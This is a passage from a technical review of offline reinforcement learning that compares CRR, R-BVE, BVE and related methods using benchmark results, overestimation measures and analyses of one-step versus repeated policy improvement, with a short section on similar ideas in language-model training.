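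No variant does best on every task. The binary filters do best on cartpole and walker, where a few good examples are enough and exponential weighting makes the policy copy too many poor ones. On humanoid run, the binary filter keeps only 10–12% of the logged actions and binary max 2–5%, which Wang and colleagues suspect is too few to learn from. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (Żołna, Novikov and colleagues, 2020) lists 3,000 episodes for humanoid run and 40 for cartpole, at 1,000 steps each. The shortage is relative to the task, since even 2% of the humanoid log is 60,000 steps and the whole cartpole log is 40,000.

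Żołna's team, which included Gulcehre, also tested how well the filter works on bad data. They trained CRR on rewards from a learned model, then doubled the logs by adding episodes from poor policies. On walker walk, CRR's score barely changed, from 829 to 836, while behavior cloning's score fell 37%. On humanoid run, CRR's score fell 27%, so the filter does not remove all the harm from bad data.

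### When the filter copies too much

Wang and colleagues found that with binary max, the better the agent scored, the larger the share of logged actions it copied. The share should instead fall as a policy improves, because fewer logged actions should be better than the policy's own.

The proposed explanation is overestimation. A better policy raises the critic's targets, which raises the estimates for logged actions, including poor ones. Some poor actions then pass the filter, and the policy starts to copy them, which can eventually lower its score. The evidence is a correlation, which could also arise if copying more actions made some agents better. Still, a rising share of copied actions is an easy warning sign to check, because tracking it doesn't require running the policy.

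### Resampling actions at run time

CRR can also use the critic to choose actions after training. It samples several actions from the trained policy and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(Q/β). With three candidates valued at 5, 6 and 7 and β = 1, the probabilities are about 9%, 24% and 67%. The normalizing constant is easy to compute because it is a sum over only the sampled candidates.

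In the experiments, the policy was a mixture of five Gaussians, and the team turned off the noise within each, so resampling chose among at most five actions. The gains for the exponential variant were modest. Its score rose from 902 to 918 on the humanoid corridor task and from 371 to 422 on a humanoid task with walls, but fell from 471 to 459 on a rodent maze task. The scores in the table above include resampling.

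Lin and colleagues take this idea further by training the policy only by cloning, so that all improvement comes from using the critic to choose among the policy's proposals. With a critic trained by implicit Q-learning (IQL), a later method that learns values without evaluating unseen actions, this raised the success rate across 30 tasks from 48% to 68%.

### Later tests of the recipe

Kang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, showed how much CRR depends on implementation details. On nine simulated locomotion tasks, better choices raised its total score from 525.2 to 702.3, slightly above IQL's 692.4. The largest drops came from removing the second critic, which lets the method use the lower of two estimates (20.8%), and from removing layer normalization (16.5%). Kang's team used a plain three-layer network, whereas the original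 CRR network already had layer normalization, so part of the gain probably comes from restoring it.

The improved version of CRR still failed on six maze tasks with long-delayed rewards, where its scores totaled 41.9, compared with 384.0 for IQL. Kang and colleagues nevertheless recommend trying CRR and IQL first, because both performed well on logs from fixed policies and on logs of whole training runs.

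Weighted cloning is also limited because it can only favor actions in the dataset. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) compared it with training a policy to maximize the critic's estimates directly, using a cloning term to keep the policy near the data. The second approach was as good or better in 15 of 16 settings when both methods used the same critic and were tuned separately. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the weighted cloning but copies improved versions of the logged actions.

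### The same ideas in language models

Gulcehre's later work on language models uses similar tools. In *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) had a model generate translations, then trained on those that a reward model scored above a threshold. Plain cloning gave the best reward scores. They warn that such a threshold can favor risky choices when outcomes are random, as in the bandit, but treat translation as deterministic. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) start from the same formula as CRR's exponential weight, with a reference model in place of the behavior policy. They solve the problem of the normalizing constant by replacing each reward with its rank among the reference model's answers, as a fraction between 0 and 1. These ranks are evenly spread, so the constant is exactly β · (exp(1/β)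 − 1) for every prompt.

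## Choosing between the methods and checking the result

R-BVE as published handles only discrete actions, so CRR is the one to use for continuous actions. Either method can be used for discrete actions. Wang and colleagues tested CRR only on continuous control, but *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tests a version for discrete actions. In the discrete case, the choice depends mainly on how good the recorded play is and how much of the environment it covers.

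### Expert logs and noisy logs

Gulcehre and colleagues tested the effect of coverage on a DeepMind Lab level called seekavoid. They recorded the play of two fully trained R2D2 agents while replacing some of their actions with random ones. Each log holds 10 million steps. These are the average returns, with standard errors:

| Random actions | Return in the log | Cloning | R-BVE | BVE | CQL | Offline R2D2 |
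|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4 | 28.0 ± 7.6 | 17.1 ± 10.1 | 4.4 ± 0.9 | 12.8 ± 10.7 | 4.7 ± 3.0 |
| 1% | 40.1 | 32.4 ± 1.3 | 19.8 ± 4.9 | 4.1 ± 1.8 | 12.7 ± 5.4 | 5.5 ± 1.6 |
| 10% | 36.9 | 18.9 ± 14.4 | 31.8 ± 4.7 | 11.8 ± 4.5 | 16.3 ± 7.7 | 8.6 ± 3.0 |
| 25% | 29.7 | 17.5 ± 7.5 | 25.6 ± 7.0 | 9.0 ± 0.3 | 13.5 ± 5.1 | 13.5 ± 5.1 |

Cloning has the highest average on the cleaner logs, and R-BVE has the highest on the noisier ones. The level is deterministic, so an expert takes nearly the same path every time, and the critic learns little about what happens after any other action. Random actions provide that missing data, but they also give cloning bad actions to copy.

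The error bars are wide enough that the gap between cloning and R-BVE is more than twice its standard error only in the row with 1% random actions, so the reversal is plausible but not firmly established. No method matched the average return of the log it was trained on, so anyone who can keep running the recorded agent would do better with that. BVE did badly in every row, so R-BVE's good results depend on the ranking penalty.

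A smaller test on mountain car, a bsuite task, gave a similar result. Double DQN did poorly when the logged data contained no added noise, but nearly matched the expert when a quarter of the actions were random. Gulcehre and colleagues suggest that the noise helped by widening the data's coverage.

### Small logs

The same team trained BVE, R-BVE, Double DQN and R-DQN on progressively smaller parts of the Atari logs from the nine tuning games, and published the results only as plots. With the full logs, BVE and Double DQN score about the same. As the logs shrink, performance declines less for BVE and R-BVE than for Double DQN and R-DQN. A smaller log contains fewer of the possible actions in each kind of state, so the maximum in the Q-learning target includes more actions whose values the critic must extrapolate.

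R-DQN, which adds the ranking penalty to Q-learning, overestimates much less than Double DQN on the full logs, but its overestimation grows by many orders of magnitude when data is scarce. R-BVE and R-DQN scored nearly the same on the 37 held-out Atari games, so a small log is the clearest reason to prefer R-BVE.

Gulcehre and colleagues also split the logs into episodes with above-average and below-average returns. BVE beat Q-learning on both sets. Cloning only the above-average episodes worked considerably better than cloning everything, though still worse than BVE. This filtered cloning needs no critic, so it is an easy baseline to run on any new log.

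### BVE and CRR on the same logs

*A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* compares nine algorithms on 150 logs from six small environments. The algorithms include BVE and the binary max variant of CRR, but not the full R-BVE. A score of 0 matches a random policy, and 1 matches the best policy an online agent found. The results below are for three of the environments: balancing a pole on a cart, driving an underpowered car up a hill, and crossing a small grid that contains lava.

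| Log | Pole: BVE | Pole: CRR | Car: BVE | Car: CRR | Lava: BVE | Lava: CRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 0.96 | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 1.09 |
| 80% random, 20% expert data | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 1.11 |
| An online agent's whole training run | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 1.07 | 0.85 |
| Expert with 20% random actions | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
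| Expert | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.60 |

CRR scores higher in nine of the fifteen pairs and is much steadier, with a lowest score of 0.38 compared with 0.10 for BVE. Across all six environments, BVE tended to need logs with many different state-action pairs. CRR also did well on narrow logs if the recorded play was good. On the three sets of expert logs in the table, however, CRR scored about the same as plain cloning, which scored 0.65, 0.79 and 0.65.

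BVE's poor score on the car task with logs of whole training runs (0.15) must come from how it learned its values, not from taking only one improvement step. A method that takes the same single step but learns the same values from observed returns, without bootstrapping, scored 0.99 on those logs. BVE did better than that method on Atari and on random logs of the car task (0.70 against 0.14). It is therefore worth training both kinds of critic when a log contains whole episodes.

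The table probably understates the full R-BVE's performance, since the ranking penalty raised the average return from 4.4 to 17.1 on the noise-free seekavoid log. With discrete actions, R-BVE is worth trying when the log is varied, while cloning or CRR is a better fit for a narrow log of good play.

### Measuring overestimation

After training, the obvious thing to check is whether the critic's estimates are too high. Gulcehre and colleagues run the trained policy for 100 episodes and calculate:

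overestimation error = average of max( Q(s, a) − G(s), 0 )²

Here G(s) is the discounted sum of rewards that the policy collects from state s onwards. Suppose the critic's estimates in four states are 5, 8, 3 and 10, and the values of G(s) are 6, 5, 3 and 8. The differences are −1, 3, 0 and 2. An underestimate counts as zero, so the −1 becomes 0, and the error is the mean of the squares, (0 + 9 + 0 + 4)/4 = 3.25.

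On the nine Atari tuning games, Double DQN had the largest error, followed by R-DQN, BVE and R-BVE. Part of BVE's advantage comes from the comparison itself, because its critic estimates the behavior policy's return, while G is the return of the greedy policy, which is usually higher. BVE's estimates can therefore contain large errors and still stay below G.

Randomness in the returns also raises the error. If the return from a state is 0 or 10 with equal probability, the correct estimate is 5, yet the squared error averages (25 + 25)/2 = 25. The error is useful for comparing critics in one environment, but there is no fixed threshold for a good critic.

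The measure needs access to the environment, which a purely offline user lacks. The logged returns are samples of the values that BVE's critic estimates, so as a partial substitute, a BVE user can set some episodes aside before training and compare the critic's estimates with the returns from those episodes. This checks only logged actions, not the unseen ones that cause most of the problems. It does not work for CRR, because CRR's critic estimates the value of a newer policy. CRR users can instead track whether the share of logged actions being copied rises during training.

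### How the teams selected their scores

Wang and colleagues saved a snapshot of each CRR agent every 50,000 updates. They ran every snapshot in the environment for 300 episodes and reported the best one from each of three training runs. If the snapshots from one run scored 600, 850 and 700, they would report 850 for that run, but a user who kept the last snapshot would get 700. A user who has only the logged data cannot tell which snapshot is best.

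The team treated the competing methods the same way, so selecting peak scores distorts the ranking less than it distorts the scores. It still favors methods whose performance swings widely during training. *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* also reports peak scores.

The R-BVE team scored the final snapshot on Atari and averaged scores over the last 100 updates on DeepMind Lab. These results are closer to what a user would get from one training run with the same settings, although the team had tuned the DeepMind Lab settings in the environment.

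### The rank of the critic's features

One possible warning sign that can be checked without the environment is the effective rank of the critic's last hidden layer, which measures how many independent features the network is using. To compute it, one collects the layer's outputs for a batch of states in a matrix and finds the matrix's singular values. The effective rank is the smallest number of singular values, counted from the largest, that make up at least 99% of the sum of all of them. If the values are 50, 30, 19.5 and 0.5, the top three make up 99.5% of the sum, so the effective rank is 3.

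Earlier work had found that this rank can collapse during offline training, and that performance was often worse when it did. In *An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL*, Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) tested whether the rank is a reliable guide to performance. They mainly used offline DQN, trained on logs from bsuite, Atari and DeepMind Lab.

On Atari, a higher rank went with higher scores when the team tested one algorithm with small minibatches and a few learning rates. When they added more models and a wider range of settings, the relationship disappeared and almost reversed. Many choices affect the rank without affecting performance. For example, changing the activation function or adding an extra training loss could raise the rank without improving the score. The team therefore calls simple readings of the rank misleading.

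Early in training, the rank drops to a very low value while the network learns simple behavior. The network then learns the complex behavior that earns high returns. In some runs, the rank later collapses, the network loses capacity, and performance falls. A low rank can therefore mean that training has barely begun or that it has gone on too long. The rank may help track one run with fixed settings, but it is a poor way to choose between R-BVE and CRR, or between two learning rates.

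### Does repeated improvement help?

Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared a single improvement step, like R-BVE's, with repeated improvement on the simulated robots of D4RL. All their versions used the same policy update, which favors actions the critic rates more highly and penalizes the policy for moving away from a cloned behavior policy. The one-step version trains a critic for the behavior policy until it converges, then improves the policy once. The multi-step version repeats this process several times, each time evaluating the new policy before improving it. The iterative version alternates small updates to the critic and the policy, as CRR does.

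The team tried six penalty strengths for each version and trained each with ten random seeds. These are the averages for three robots, on a scale where 100 matches an expert:

| Policy that produced the log | One step | Multi-step | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 74.8 | 56.6 | 59.0 |
| Medium and expert | 102.2 | 90.4 | 94.8 |
| Random | 6.9 | 11.4 | 10.4 |

Brandfonbrener and colleagues blame two problems for the weaker results of repeated improvement. As the learned policy moves away from the behavior policy, fewer logged actions resemble its own, so its value is harder to estimate. Each round also reuses the same data, so the policy keeps exploiting the same errors. To separate these problems, the team trained new critics on independent data from the same behavior policy. The new critics' errors still grew as the learned policy moved away, but without the upward bias, which is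 good evidence that reusing the data causes the overestimation.

Their grid-world example shows how this happens. One state always gives a reward of 1, and many others give noisy rewards that average −0.5. In a log of 100 episodes, a few of the bad states look good by luck, and further rounds of improvement steer the policy towards them. But when the team changed the behavior policy to visit the noisy states more often and reach the good one less reliably, multi-step improvement did far better. The log then gave more accurate reward estimates, and one step of improvement was not enough to carry the good state's value back to distant states.

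This also helps explain the results on random logs. Random play covers many actions, but its values are a poor guide to the return a competent policy could achieve. On the random log for the half-cheetah robot, the best earlier iterative result was 35.4, against 6.9 for the best one-step method. Adding a small amount of data from the medium policy was enough for the one-step method to outperform the iterative version. These experiments support R-BVE's basic idea but don't directly test CRR, which copies logged actions instead of following the critic's estimates.

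Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues cite further support from Mathieu and colleagues (2021), who found that methods with a single improvement step did well on tasks with very many actions and low coverage.

Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, did not test R-BVE, and they use "step" in a different sense. They start from TD3+BC, which trains a policy network, or actor, to raise the critic's estimates while staying close to the logged actions. A step budget sets how far the actor may move. Their alternative splits this budget equally among four actors. The first stays near the logged actions, each later one stays near the actor before it, and only the last is used. In both versions, the critic keeps learning from an improving policy throughout training, so even the single-actor version is not one-step learning in R-BVE's sense.

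| Step budget | One actor | Chain of four actors |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.5 | 66.6 | 69.1 |
| Above 1.5, up to 10 | 41.9 | 79.9 |
| Above 10, up to 40 | 19.3 | 41.4 |

These are averages over nine locomotion tasks. Most of the 38-point difference in the middle row did not come from taking more steps. In this range, the last actor in the chain scored 9.1 points more than the first, so about three quarters of the difference was already present in the first actor, which stayed closer to the data. The first actor is ordinary TD3+BC with a quarter of the budget, and only this actor affects the critic's targets. Choi and colleagues also chose the boundaries of the three ranges after seeing the results.

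More steps can also hurt performance. In a separate experiment, the first actor learned by advantage-weighted cloning, which resembles CRR's exponential variant, and later actors took further steps from it. On expert logs for two robots, the first actor alone performed well at a budget of 1.5, but longer chains collapsed. On a more varied log for one of these robots, longer chains helped at some budgets.

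### What weighted cloning leaves unused

CRR's caution can limit its performance. Park and colleagues found that weighted cloning, the kind of update CRR uses, usually gets less out of a critic than following the critic's estimates directly. Brandfonbrener and colleagues' one-step results give this finding some support. They compared the two kinds of update, both using a critic for the behavior policy, on twelve locomotion logs. Exponentially weighted cloning averaged 55.8, while directly raising the critic's estimates averaged 61.4 and was better on ten of the twelve logs. The largest exception was a log of the hopper robot's training, on which weighted cloning scored 94.1 and the direct update 71.0.

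Direct updates can fail badly, though. On the two expert logs where Choi and colleagues' weighted actor did well, an actor that followed the critic's estimates failed even without a chain. The same budget allows different amounts of movement under the two updates, so the direct one may have gone too far. A user who can test in an environment can find a safer setting and may gain from the direct update, but a user who has only the log cannot see such a failure before deployment and has more reason to accept CRR's smaller improvements.
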